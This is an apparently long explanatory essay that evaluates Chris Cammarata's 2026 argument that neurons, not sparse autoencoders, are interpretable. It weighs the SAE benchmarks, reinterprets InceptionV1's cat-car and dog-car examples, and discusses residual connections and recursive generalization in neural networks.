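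That zero did a lot to discredit neurons. It was measured carefully, but by one rater and on about the smallest language model anyone would study. A model that has to fit everything it has learned about language into 512 neurons is under much more pressure to use each neuron for several things than a model with hundreds of thousands. The result is therefore only weak evidence about large models, though it is strong evidence about the one tested.

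The SAE's reconstruction was also incomplete. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with it, the model kept 79 percent of the benefit it normally got from the layer. The largest dictionary raised this to 94.5 percent, but it used 131,072 entries to explain 512 neurons.

### Simple methods beat the new tool

Researchers soon trained SAEs on much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. By the time Cammarata's essay appeared, SAEs had performed poorly in a series of tests.

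Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested whether SAE features were useful for steering, which means changing a model's activations as it generates text to make a chosen concept appear. They used 500 concepts for each layer they studied in two of Google's Gemma models. A language model scored each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction and whether it read fluently. The researchers combined the three scores so that failure on any one made the total low.

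SAEs averaged 0.165, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. That comparison may be unfair, since developers train these models to follow prompts. The SAEs' loss to difference-in-means, which scored 0.239, is harder to excuse. In this method, a researcher averages the activations on texts that contain the concept, subtracts the average for texts that don't, and uses the result as the direction.

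SAEs also did poorly at detecting whether a text contained a concept. They scored 0.695, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while difference-in-means scored 0.942. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the best SAE feature for each concept, the score rose to 0.917, about the same as a method that only counted words (0.914). Picking features this way did not improve steering.

They acknowledged that bad labels partly explained the result. The concepts came from a public catalogue of SAE features, which a language model had described, often in shallow terms, so a feature could fail because its description was wrong. The experiment is also not evidence for studying neurons instead, because difference-in-means, like an SAE, produces directions spread over many dimensions. It suggests that SAEs are a poor way to find useful directions for concepts that researchers can already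 name.

### What random networks revealed

A more basic worry was that SAEs might produce sensible-looking features no matter what they were trained on. Bricken and colleagues had checked for this by training an SAE on a copy of their small transformer with its weights shuffled. Most of the features it found were for single tokens, and the researchers could not make sense of the rest.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the check on models with up to about seven billion parameters. For each SAE, they sampled 100 features and had a language model explain them. They then gave the language model passages with marked tokens and had it use the explanation to decide whether those tokens activated the feature. In the larger models, explanations for the random networks often scored about as well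 as those for the trained ones. The gap was clearer in small models, which is consistent with the earlier result.

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a good score can't show that an SAE has found something the network learned. SAEs most likely score well on random networks because text has a sparse structure of its own, which these networks preserve. But the scores didn't capture a difference in the features. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as expected of more abstract concepts, while in random networks they stayed tied to one token or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore criticized the scores and did not claim that SAEs find nothing real.

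In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) went further by creating data that was certain to contain superposition. They packed 3,200 known features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE a dictionary of exactly the right size. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data. Yet three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 percent.

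The features the SAEs recovered were nearly all among the most common. The toy model implies that rare features are the most likely to be in superposition, so the SAEs were missing the features researchers most needed them to find. Still, the best type of SAE recovered 99.9 percent of the features when all were equally common, so the task was possible in principle.

Korznikov and colleagues handicapped SAEs trained on real language models, whose true features nobody knows. They froze parts of the SAEs at random values or, in one version, let each dictionary direction move no more than about 37 degrees from a random start. A random direction in a space with more than 2,000 dimensions will rarely be that close to any particular feature. The handicapped SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing specific facts, while normal SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. If an SAE can score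 this well with largely random directions, its scores are poor evidence that it has found the network's own features.

### How SAE researchers answered

Some defenders argued that critics had tested SAEs on the wrong task. *Position* (2025) accepts that SAEs may be worse than simpler methods when a researcher already knows which concept to detect or steer. But simpler methods such as difference-in-means require examples of the concept, while an SAE can find concepts that nobody thought to look for, such as a hidden source of bias in a model's decisions. This is a fair description of the simpler methods' limits, but it doesn't explain how a researcher should decide whether a surprising discovery is real, and the work on random networks made that question harder to answer.

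Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, disputed the steering result itself. They suspected that the features were better than their labels, so they relabelled the features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic. A feature active mainly on posts tagged "baseball" got that label. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature. On several of the sites, the SAE features then steered about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, had in *AxBench*, though not as well as prompting.

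This is good evidence that poor labels had hidden some useful features. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and labels for each site, so their result provides little evidence about the rest of the dictionary. They also called steering with SAEs a kind of "controlled damage" to the model, more useful in research than in products.

Researchers did not return to neurons after these criticisms. The critics had compared SAEs with prompts, averages and random baselines, but SAEs still did better when compared with single neurons. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2025 study in which Fereidouni and colleagues found that SAE features came closer to having a single meaning than a language model's own neurons did. In October 2026, the month of Cammarata's essay, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described polysemantic neurons as a primary bottleneck in reverse engineering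 networks.

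## Were the two best-known examples of tangled neurons misread?

Cammarata now argues that each of the two examples has a single visual explanation. He says neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1, which was thought to detect cats and cars, detects a V shape, and the dog neurons that seemed to store a car detect objects that face the camera. 雷峰网 describes the experiments behind both explanations.

### A V shape in place of cats and cars

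*Feature Visualization* (2017) first drew attention to neuron 4e:55. It showed several images generated to activate the neuron but differ from one another, and they contained cats, foxes and cars. Three years later, Olah and colleagues argued that the whiskers, furry legs and shiny metal in such images ruled out any "subtle shared feature".

Cammarata thinks there is an obvious shared feature. According to 雷峰网, the neuron responds to the pointed face of a fox, a burst of flame, the tapering front of a car and the V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat. Round faces, balls and wheels push its total below zero. The flames and the fireboat are the most persuasive examples, because nobody who thought the neuron detected cats and cars would have predicted them. The foxes are weaker evidence, because they had already turned up in 2017 and look a lot like cats.

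The whiskers may come from the program that optimizes the image, which keeps any change that raises the activation, including changes that would never occur in a photograph. Cammarata compares this to reward hacking, in which a system reaches a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. ImageNet has many cats and dogs, so InceptionV1 has strong detectors for their fur and whiskers, and the program can gain some extra activation by adding fur or whiskers to a V. *Feature Visualization* had already pointed out that forcing the images to differ from one another can also introduce unrelated details, such as eyes.

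If the whiskers came from the pressure to make the images differ, they are not evidence of what the neuron detects. If they appeared because they raised the activation, then 4e:55 responds at least a little to whiskers, and not only to the V. Editing a photograph of a cat could test this. If the neuron detects a V, painting out the whiskers should change its activation little, while rounding off the outline of the face should change it a lot.

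Cammarata's team also changed how they made the images, tuning the program's constraints so that each image activated the neuron by the same route through the network as real photographs do. This should remove many of the tricks. But according to *Feature Visualization*, strong constraints make an optimized image more realistic at the risk of showing things that merely tend to accompany what the neuron detects, while weak ones let it fill up with patterns that don't occur in real life. Testing the neuron on simple drawings would avoid both problems. The curve detectors passed such a test in 2020. Drawn Vs of different sizes and angles would be an obvious equivalent for 4e:55, but 雷峰网 doesn't mention one.

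"V shape" is also a loose description. Roofs, shirt collars, open books and forked branches all contain Vs. If the neuron doesn't activate for most of them, it detects something narrower, and "cats and cars" might predict its behaviour better than "V" does. A pair of furry legs can form an upside-down V, but this supports the V explanation only if upside-down Vs without fur also activate the neuron.

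### What the negative end adds

Cammarata also looked at what lowers the neuron's total, which is a real improvement on looking only at what raises it. The four-pixel corner detector shows why. It could pass for a detector of two bars, but that description doesn't imply which picture should give the lowest total. If it detects a corner, the lowest total should come from the corner's exact reverse, with only the bottom right pixel dark. That pixel has a weight of −2 and the threshold is 2, so the total is −2 − 2 = −4, the lowest of all sixteen pictures.

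Similarly, round things at the negative end of 4e:55 are unsurprising if the neuron responds to a "V shape", but the label "cats and cars" gives no reason to expect them. A V shape would also explain why the neuron responds to the fronts of cars in particular, since a car seen from the side shows its round wheels.

This argument has limits in InceptionV1. The model turns negative totals into zero, so later layers can't distinguish a picture that scores slightly below zero from one that scores far below it. Training therefore never rewarded 4e:55 for giving circles a very low total. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha et al., 2024) compared the photographs that most raise InceptionV1 neurons' totals with those that most lower them. In the first layer, the two sets were roughly colour-reversed versions of each other, such as orange above black and black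 above orange. In late layers such as 5a, the pairing looked arbitrary. People could learn to predict one set from the other in the first layer, but not in later ones.

Layer 4e comes immediately before 5a, so an intelligible opposite there would be unusual. That makes the round shapes more interesting if they are real, but it also means that someone who inspected many neurons in these layers, hoping to find opposites, would probably find a few by chance. A useful test would be to show the images that activate 4e:55 most to people who have never heard of the V hypothesis, then ask them to pick out the images that lower its total.

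Superposition could also produce a meaningless negative end. When unrelated features overlap, a network may use negative weights to cancel the resulting false signals. Hamblin and colleagues warn that this cancellation looks just like a feature's genuine opposite. A ball might therefore lower the total of 4e:55 for reasons unrelated to its roundness.

They recommend studying images that strongly raise and lower a neuron's total at the same time, because negative weights then change what the next layer receives. A pointed car bonnet between two round headlights would be a good test image for 4e:55. If Cammarata is right, covering the headlights should make the neuron more active.

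### The dogs that faced the camera

The other example, the original illustration of superposition, involves several neurons. One is a car neuron in layer 4c, evidently the one OpenAI lists as 4c:447, which is built from a wheel detector and a window detector in layer 4b. Its strongest connections are to neurons in the next layer that looked like dog detectors. Cammarata now says these neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and looks symmetrical, whatever the object is.

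He blames the mistake on the way the program searches for images. It climbs toward higher activation like a walker in fog who always takes the steepest way up. A neuron for camera-facing objects would have separate hills for dogs, cars and other things. InceptionV1 must distinguish about a hundred breeds of dog, so it has many neurons for dog parts, and these make the dog hill easy to find from almost any starting point. Once on the dog hill, the program can't reach the car hill without first lowering the activation, so nearly every image it produces shows a dog.

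*Feature Visualization* had earlier described a similar case, a neuron in layer 4a whose optimized image had eyes and looked like the top of a dog's head. More varied optimized images suggested that the neuron mainly responded to the texture of fur. Photographs supported this, including one of a spoon that resembled dog fur in texture and colour.

Photographs don't fully solve the problem, because they come from the same collection, ImageNet. If most of the symmetrical, camera-facing things in it are dogs, the photographs that most activate a pose neuron will mostly show dogs too. A fair test needs equal numbers of dogs, cars, owls and buses, each photographed from the front and from the side. If these neurons detect pose, a bus seen from the front should activate them more than a dog in profile, while the opposite result would mean they are dog neurons.

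The pose reading fits what researchers already knew about InceptionV1, which has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right and so represents which way a head is turned. But those pathways are specific to dogs, and Cammarata's reading requires neurons that respond to pose in both dogs and cars.

### Does anything read the car back out?

Even if the neurons detect dogs, the circuit is an example of superposition only if a later part of the network recovers the car from them. Suppose a car raises three dog neurons by 1 each, while each of three breeds of dog raises only one of them. A later neuron that adds the three activations and subtracts a threshold of 2 has an activation of 3 − 2 = 1 for a car. For any one breed, the result is 1 − 2 = −1, which becomes zero. The later neuron therefore detects cars, although all its inputs come from dog neurons.

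Olah and colleagues assumed that a later layer could tell cars and dogs apart, but never showed a neuron that did. Cammarata now writes that "nothing reads that combination" and calls the circuit ordinary generalization and composition.

雷峰网's account seems to contradict Cammarata's, but both could be right. It reports that the car signal picks up information that the object faces forward, then continues into circuits that classify cars and circuits that classify dogs. A later car neuron might use "faces the camera" as one of several clues, along with wheels and shiny metal, without recovering "car" from the supposed dog neurons alone.

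The difference between composition and superposition is small here, however. InceptionV1 has no connections that skip a layer, so all information about a car must pass through layer 4d, which contains the supposed dog neurons, to reach later layers. If 4d has no neuron for cars, later neurons must detect cars by combining neurons that respond to other things. This is superposition if those other things are unrelated to cars, but Cammarata would call it composition if they are properties of cars, such as facing the camera. The conclusion therefore depends on what the neurons in 4d detect, which is why the test with buses and dogs in profile is important.

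Cammarata's team used AI agents to trace gradients and run ablations on the circuit. Gradient tracing estimates how much an earlier neuron contributes to a later one by multiplying the earlier neuron's activation by the effect that a small change in it would have. Hamblin and colleagues tested this kind of estimate on several image models. For most inner layers, the estimated contributions to a category added up to nearly the right total, but for the pixels they did not. The method should therefore be reasonably reliable for a circuit in the middle of the network.

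Ablation is more direct, since it switches off part of the network and measures what changes. It also avoids a weakness in the 2020 work. Many connections in InceptionV1 pass through an intermediate step that includes setting negative values to zero, but the weights that Olah and colleagues displayed left this out.

Researchers could test the two accounts by cutting the connections between the car neuron and the supposed dog neurons, then running the model on cars seen from the front and from the side. The cut should mainly affect front views if those neurons carry pose, and both views about equally if they store "car". If it affects neither, nothing later in the model depends on the connections, and the circuit is not a good example of either account. 雷峰网 gives no figures for Cammarata's ablations, so his claim that nothing uses the combination rests mainly on his description of what the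 agents found. The claim is also hard to establish, because many later neurons could each recover a small part of the car signal, and a search for a single car detector would miss them.

### One circuit and no published second

If Cammarata is right about both examples, the best-known illustrations of superposition in InceptionV1, a real image model, are not evidence that it occurs there. This wouldn't show that superposition is rare, and the toy models still show that training can produce it.

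Cammarata supports his case by noting that the car circuit was "the only one I ever saw", and that he knows of no second published circuit with the right shape. Such a circuit needs a neuron with one clear meaning, a next layer that spreads this meaning over neurons with unrelated jobs, and a later layer that recovers it. To recognize one, researchers would have to understand neurons in three successive layers, and understanding the curve detectors alone took months. After 2022, much of the field also moved from studying individual neurons to using sparse autoencoders, so few people would have come across a second case. The lack of one is therefore weak evidence that superposition is rare, but better evidence that researchers became confident too early. They had treated superposition as a general fact about networks, yet their standard example from a real network was a single circuit, and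 one of the two people who found it no longer believes in it.

Mixed neurons are much easier to find than circuits of this kind. The LessWrong post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* claims that every serious attempt to interpret neurons in realistic image or text models has found some. But as its title suggests, a mixed neuron isn't enough to establish superposition. Some mixtures also look less strange on inspection. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to turtle shells and to fretted instruments such as guitars, perhaps because both have a surface divided by regular lines. A similar explanation is harder to find for the neuron in Anthropic's small language model that responded to academic citations and Korean text, among other things. But nobody has traced a circuit through that neuron to show that a later part of the model separates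 these inputs.

A closer candidate comes from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the follow-up paper Cammarata co-wrote. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) accept that "some neurons are genuinely polysemantic". They describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second role for tornadoes, and they trace two circuits to see how a language model distinguishes between a neuron's different meanings. Superposition requires later parts of a network to make that distinction. Under superposition the meanings can be related or unrelated, but Cammarata's alternative requires a connection between them. Colorado and tornadoes could be connected by the weather on the Great Plains, or by the last three letters of "Colorado" and "tornado". Either link is weak evidence for his view unless someone can show that it influenced how the neuron developed.

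*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in another language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The neuron is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to write "John". The neuron's output therefore has a single meaning, even though the neuron would look tangled to someone who saw only the two questions.

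They also looked for something close to the pattern that Cammarata and Olah thought they had seen in 2019, when a car seemed to be stored across many dog neurons. Facts in the model are usually spread over many neurons too, but those neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact, as Cammarata would expect. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron did contribute two unrelated concepts at once. Anyone looking for a second circuit could start with those cases.

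## Why were the deep layers of an early image model unreadable?

Even if Cammarata is right about the cat-and-car neuron and the car circuit, those were only two cases. Researchers also distrusted neurons because they couldn't make sense of most of InceptionV1's last layer. According to 雷峰网, the usual estimate at the time was that 5 percent of the layer's neurons were readable, and Cammarata recalls finding almost none that were.

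Cammarata now blames the weak tools of the time and, above all, the model's design, which he says made the late layers "overflow". If superposition were the explanation, the cause would instead be a shortage of neurons. To test his explanation, he retrained the model with an updated design but the same model size and training data.

### What changed after 2014

InceptionV1 has no connections that skip a layer, so a late layer must use some of its neurons to pass along features that earlier layers detected, such as a wheel, if the rest of the network still needs them. It must also compute something new. Cammarata's summary doesn't explain what he means by overflow, but having to do both is a plausible cause.

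Residual connections, which became standard soon after InceptionV1, remove the need for copying. They add a layer's output to its input:

*xₗ₊₁* = *xₗ* + *f*(*xₗ*)

Here *xₗ* is the input to layer *l*, and *f* is what the layer computes from it. When *f* is zero, the input passes through unchanged. The layer therefore doesn't need neurons to copy its input and can use them for new computations.

Residual connections also make deep networks easier to train. Training sends a correction backwards from the model's answer through every layer, and the correction can shrink at each step. If each of InceptionV1's nine main blocks halved it, only 1/512 of it would reach the earliest layers. A residual connection gives the correction a path where it doesn't shrink. This helps the early layers most because they are furthest from the answer, but the unreadable neurons were in the late layers. Those would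 benefit only indirectly, by building on better early layers.

Cammarata credits "architectural changes designed to help deep layers learn better" but doesn't list them in his summary. 雷峰网 gives the example of ConvNeXt, a 2022 design that has residual connections and uses other ideas from transformers. Each ConvNeXt block processes a patch of the image, expands its numbers into a hidden layer four times as wide, shrinks the result back and adds it to the block's input.

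Residual connections alone are probably not enough to make deep layers readable. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku et al., 2024) reported polysemantic neurons in ResNets, the image models that made residual connections popular, and split them into purer features by identifying the different circuits that feed each neuron. Cammarata could reply that better tools would reveal a common theme in many of these neurons, as he thinks they did for the cat-and-car neuron. Adding the design changes to InceptionV1 one at a time would show which of them matter.

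### From almost none to 99 percent

Cammarata reports that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the retrained model's last layer are easily interpretable, and that the other layers are broadly readable too. He says the model is the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands, and he has put it online for anyone to browse.

Neither his summary nor 雷峰网 specifies who judged the neurons, how many they checked or what counted as "easily interpretable". The exact rule may not matter much when the difference is this large, but the person who expects neurons to make sense shouldn't be the only one who grades them. Someone else could score a mix of neurons from the old and new image models without knowing which were which, as Jermyn did at Anthropic.

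Both the model and the tools used to view it also changed between the old figure and the new one. Cammarata had become suspicious of the tools because neurons looked clearer each time researchers improved the tools. 雷峰网 traces these improvements from the psychedelic patterns of 2009 to a later method that favours images which still activate the neuron after small shifts and rotations, and then to the current version from Cammarata's team.

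雷峰网 reports that the new tools alone made InceptionV1 much more readable but gives no figure, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the design. Some of it probably did, because the deep layers were still messy when Cammarata retrained the original architecture. That result also makes it unlikely that an unlucky training run alone made the 2014 model messy.

Superposition could also explain part of the improvement. Two models with the same number of weights can have very different numbers of neurons in their last layers, especially if one uses blocks that widen fourfold inside. If the updated model had more neurons there, fewer features would have had to share a neuron. Cammarata would need to match the width of the last layer, as well as the overall size, to rule this out.

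However, the old last layer may not have been short of room. It has 1,024 neurons and the standard ImageNet task has 1,000 categories, so each category could have had its own neuron. This makes a design fault more believable. It also makes the last layer of an image classifier a fairly easy place to find readable neurons, since people chose the categories and already have names for them.

After publishing the essay, Cammarata went further and told a questioner that better-performing models are easier to interpret. According to 雷峰网, he cited older convolutional networks (image models like InceptionV1), newer ones and transformers. However, *Measuring Per-unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* found that models that were better at classification had less interpretable units, and that the same relationship appeared during training.

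Both results could be correct. A comparison across existing models mixes many differences in design, size and training, while Cammarata held size and data constant. One particular repair could make neurons clearer even if better performance usually makes them harder to read. An automatic score may also underrate some neurons. If it depends on how alike two pictures look, it will give a low score to a neuron that responds to objects facing the camera, because a bus and a dog look nothing alike. But an automatic score applies the same rule to every model, and Cammarata's general claim is hard to accept until he does so too. When Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, asked whether cleanliness could become a standard benchmark, Cammarata said that this would not be difficult, though in his essay he warns against optimizing any single cleanliness score or relying on it too heavily.

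### Smaller models, broader neurons

Cammarata also trained versions of the updated model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly legible. The smaller models had coarser neurons, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons caused arbitrary mixing, the smallest models should have had the most mixing.

Suppose a layer has only four neurons for eight kinds of car and eight breeds of dog. It could use two neurons for broad groups of cars and two for broad groups of dogs, and give up the distinctions within each group. Or it could give each of the sixteen its own pattern, since four on-or-off neurons can form sixteen patterns. Every neuron would then respond to a mix of cars and dogs. Cammarata says he found the first arrangement.

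Another way to check this is to look at a small model's mistakes. ImageNet has separate categories for convertibles and minivans. A model that has merged its car neurons into one should confuse these two far more often than it confuses cars with dogs. If it still tells them apart reliably, some combination of neurons must encode the difference, even if the car neuron looks clean by itself. That combination could be interpretable, such as "car" plus "open roof", or it could be the kind of packing that Cammarata says he doesn't see. Neither his summary nor 雷峰网 reports the models' mistakes or how accuracy changed with size.

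### Ten neurons instead of 480

In his harshest test, Cammarata cut layer 3b of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Nothing can bypass this layer, so all the information later layers receive about the picture has to pass through those ten neurons. The original layer has many functions besides detecting curves. *Curve Detectors* studied only ten of its neurons, although 雷峰网 describes all 480 as curve detectors.

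All ten were interpretable and had broader functions than before. One responded to curves and rings, and replaced the ten detectors for curves at different angles. Two others responded to circles, which had previously been divided among a larger set of neurons. 雷峰网 doesn't describe the other seven.

This is evidence against the idea that a network mixes features arbitrarily as soon as it runs short of neurons. It is much weaker evidence against superposition as Elhage and colleagues described it, because their toy networks packed features together only when few of them were present at once. *Curve Detectors* reports that the curve neurons are active at about 10 percent of positions in an image. If the other neurons in 3b were similar, about 48 of the 480 would be active at any one position. Ten numbers are too few to preserve the strengths of 48 features and also record which features they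 were. With that much interference, the toy model predicts that the network will keep the most important features and drop the rest.

Broad features are good candidates to keep. If the network has room for only one feature, detecting some sort of curve in a patch is probably more useful than detecting a curve at one particular angle. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes the same preference for common and important features in toy models. The experiment may have cut the layer so far that the rarer features disappeared.

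The curves-and-rings neuron also fits both accounts. Ordinary coarsening would merge curves at different angles because they are alike. Superposition could merge them too, because it tends to combine features that rarely occur together, and a line can't bend in opposite directions at the same spot. A neuron that combined curves with a patch of colour would distinguish the accounts better. Cammarata found no such mixture, which counts in his favour, but more neurons would fit a description as broad as "curves and rings" than one that specifies an angle.

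The ten neurons also held more information than their number suggests. InceptionV1 applies each neuron in 3b at 784 positions in a 28-by-28 grid, so the squeezed layer could still pass on 7,840 numbers. The curves-and-rings neuron can't indicate which way a curve bends at a single position, but the positions where it is active can trace the curve's shape. A later layer could recover the angle from this trace without needing neurons with several meanings.

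A series of milder cuts, perhaps to 240 neurons and then 120, would be more informative. At those widths the network might still gain from packing features together, so clean neurons would be unexpected under the superposition account. Classification accuracy at each width would also matter, because if it collapsed, clean neurons might only mean that the network had learned much less. If accuracy barely fell, the network had kept most of what it needed, and researchers could look for where it kept it.

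### Were the SAE features any cleaner?

Cammarata also compared the original neurons with features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). According to 雷峰网, he found that the SAE features responded several times more broadly than the neurons. If SAEs separate unrelated features that share a neuron, each SAE feature should respond to a narrower range of things than a neuron does.

雷峰网 concludes from this that the features SAEs extract may well be artefacts of the SAE itself. That is too strong, because a broad feature can still be coherent, as a feature for all dogs is, and a narrow one can be mixed, such as a neuron that responds only to one breed of dog and one model of car. If an SAE's dictionary is small, each feature also has to cover a lot. 雷峰网 doesn't report the dictionary's size or how Cammarata measured breadth. He might have measured the range of angles that activate a curve detector, but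 that wouldn't work for a neuron that detects fur.

Some SAE features are narrower than neurons. Bricken and colleagues found one for Arabic script that was narrower than the closest neuron. In InceptionV1's early layers, researchers have used SAEs to find extra curve detectors for angles that the original neurons covered poorly, and to split some mixed neurons into more uniform parts.

Cammarata's finding still raises doubts about using an SAE by default. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on the final stage of a ConvNeXt that identifies aircraft. If Cammarata is right about late layers in this kind of model, Sharma could have started with the network's own neurons. A researcher should at least check whether the SAE's features are easier to understand than the neurons they replace.

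### From photographs to text

Cammarata's explanation for InceptionV1, that it lacked residual connections, doesn't extend well to language models, because transformers have them. Researchers found few readable neurons in GPT-2 XL and in the small transformer whose typical neuron Jermyn scored at zero, even though both models have residual connections. For these models, Cammarata has to rely on his other explanations, such as weak tools or the models' small size.

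Text also contains an enormous number of names and facts that come up only occasionally, whereas ImageNet has roughly similar numbers of pictures in each category, so a classifier trained on it has few rare categories to store. Such rare features should be the most likely to share neurons, so an image classifier can look clean without having had to store them.

No one has repeated the size experiment in the same form on language models. The nearest equivalent is inneratom-ai's study of 23 open models, the largest roughly 130 times the size of the smallest. It measured sparsity but didn't test whether the neurons in smaller models stand for broader concepts.

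Residual connections may also have moved superposition rather than removed it. In a transformer, they create a residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in this stream but not in the neurons, partly because the stream has a much greater need for compression. The same could be true of Cammarata's updated image model, whose neurons no longer have to carry everything forward. He could squeeze a layer of that model as hard as he squeezed 3b and still find clean neurons, because the residual connections could carry the information instead.

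## What does recursive generalization explain, and could it be wrong?

Cammarata relies mostly on recursive generalization to explain neurons in language models that still seem to have several jobs. As a neuron grows during training, he writes, "it sprouts offshoots the way a tree branch sprouts sub-branches". Each offshoot is related to the one it grew from, but two distant offshoots may have nothing obvious in common.

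In Cammarata's main example, the neuron first responded to "iy", then also to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". The link is "diy", which contains the letters "iy" and is short for "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the neuron's responses to "iy" and the full phrase would think the two had nothing in common.

雷峰网 describes an image neuron with more branches. It starts with yellow rapeseed flowers, then extends to other yellow things and to round things such as balls. Another branch leads from flower fields to the dogs that run in them, and the neuron eventually responds to green broccoli too. In Cammarata's language example, a geology neuron has an offshoot for Cesium, a software library for drawing maps and globes.

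### How training could extend a neuron

Ordinary training might produce such branches. For example, a simplified "iy" neuron could have two inputs. The first is 1 if the text contains "iy", and the second is 1 if the text is about making or repairing things at home. The neuron starts with weights of 1 and 0 and a threshold of 0.5. On "diy", both inputs are 1, so the activation is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. On "do it yourself", only the second input is 1, so the total is −0.5 and the neuron is inactive.

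Suppose a stronger activation on "diy" would help the model predict the next word. Training then raises the weight of every input present, including the second. If each update adds 0.2 to both weights and the threshold stays fixed, the weights are 1.6 and 0.6 after three updates. "Do it yourself" now produces an activation of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the neuron responds to the phrase even though none of the updates involved the phrase. Training can then strengthen this response and start another branch from it.

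In this simple network, training can't adjust the neuron on a text that leaves it well below its threshold, because a tiny change in the weights would still leave its activation at zero. So the neuron's new roles begin on texts that already activate it a little. Many current language models use smoother activation functions that loosen this restriction, but the tendency should remain.

Growth by small steps favours related things but doesn't guarantee them. Weights are random when training starts, so a neuron may respond slightly to two unrelated things, and training could strengthen both responses. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks in the ordinary way, and those networks packed unrelated features together. Growth by small steps is therefore compatible with superposition, and Cammarata needs the further claim that the steps nearly always lead to something related.

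### The angel neuron

The idea goes back to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, which describes "conjoined" neurons in CLIP, such as one that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Goh and colleagues thought such a neuron generalized in several directions from a superficial overlap, in this case the similar names. They placed conjoined neurons midway between neurons that detect one shared detail and neurons that detect independent things.

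Another example is an angel neuron that responds to "Los Angeles" and to California on a map. It resembles the "iy" case because spelling connects angels to the city and geography connects the city to the state. But in 2021 Cammarata had not yet watched neurons grow during training, so he couldn't tell whether the responses had appeared in that order.

He has since done so, and reports that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. When he retrained the original InceptionV1, he followed the least legible neurons he could find and concluded that they had overgrown into "reasonable, adjacent territory". That was a sensible choice, because the clearest neurons would have taught him little about apparent mixtures. But he judged what counted as adjacent himself.

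### Where the two accounts disagree

Superposition and recursive generalization could both produce a neuron with five roles, but they predict different combinations of roles. In the toy models, superposition favoured features that rarely occur together, whatever they meant. "Diy" and "do it yourself" would fit that pattern, since the model reads only one of them at a time, but superposition gives no reason to expect them to mean the same thing. One such pair could be luck or a well-chosen example. If most of the roles in a random sample of neurons were related, that would be hard to explain by superposition.

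A defender of superposition could reply that "diy" and "do it yourself" are a single feature. The disagreement would then be only about why the same neuron also responds to the letters "iy".

The two accounts also imply different training histories. If Cammarata is right, each new role should be close to one the neuron already has, so "do it yourself" shouldn't appear before "diy". Under superposition, a new role could appear wherever it caused little interference. An intermediate role might fade later in training, which would make the finished neuron look arbitrary unless its history were examined.

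A less obvious test is to retrain a model from a different random start. Under superposition, each run should produce different groupings, because many are almost equally good. Recursive generalization also allows the groupings to differ, since a neuron's starting point is partly luck, but it requires them to make sense each time.

Goh and colleagues saw something like this when they compared several CLIP models. Every model had a neuron for Australia, but some had none for the United Kingdom, which a Europe neuron seemed to cover instead. Some models had several neurons for parts of Africa, while others had only one. The groupings changed but remained geographical, as Cammarata would expect. However, the models also differed in size, and "iy" has no obvious larger group to join, as a country does. If several training runs each produced a neuron that joined "iy" to "do it yourself", the pairing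 would probably not be a coincidence.

When a network has less capacity, recursive generalization predicts broader neurons, while superposition predicts more mixtures of unrelated features. Cammarata's cut to ten neurons was too severe to distinguish well between these explanations.

### Many roads lead to broccoli

People can find a connection between almost any two things if they are looking for one. 雷峰网 links broccoli to the neuron through flower fields. But broccoli is also round, and it is a close relative of rapeseed, with similar yellow flowers when it blooms. Each explanation sounds reasonable, and a person looking only at the finished neuron can't tell which, if any, describes what happened in training. Similarly, the geology neuron could have come to respond to the Cesium library through maps, or through minerals and the metal of the same name.

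A plausible chain of three steps between two concepts is very weak evidence by itself, because such chains are easy to find. Suppose that only 1 percent of pairs of concepts have an obvious connection, and that a person can draw on 10,000 concepts. For any two concepts, we would expect 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 other concept that connects to both, and the chance that at least one exists is about 63 percent. With two intermediate concepts, we would expect about 10,000² × 0.01³ = 100 chains. These numbers are only illustrative, because real concepts form clusters.

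Goh and colleagues had already said that the overlaps in conjoined neurons might be coincidences. For example, their neuron for waste containers also responds to necklaces. They offer no connection between the two, but someone looking for one could say that both have a round opening.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a wider version of this problem. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. These analyses involved many statistical tests with no correction for the number of tests, so some came out positive by chance.

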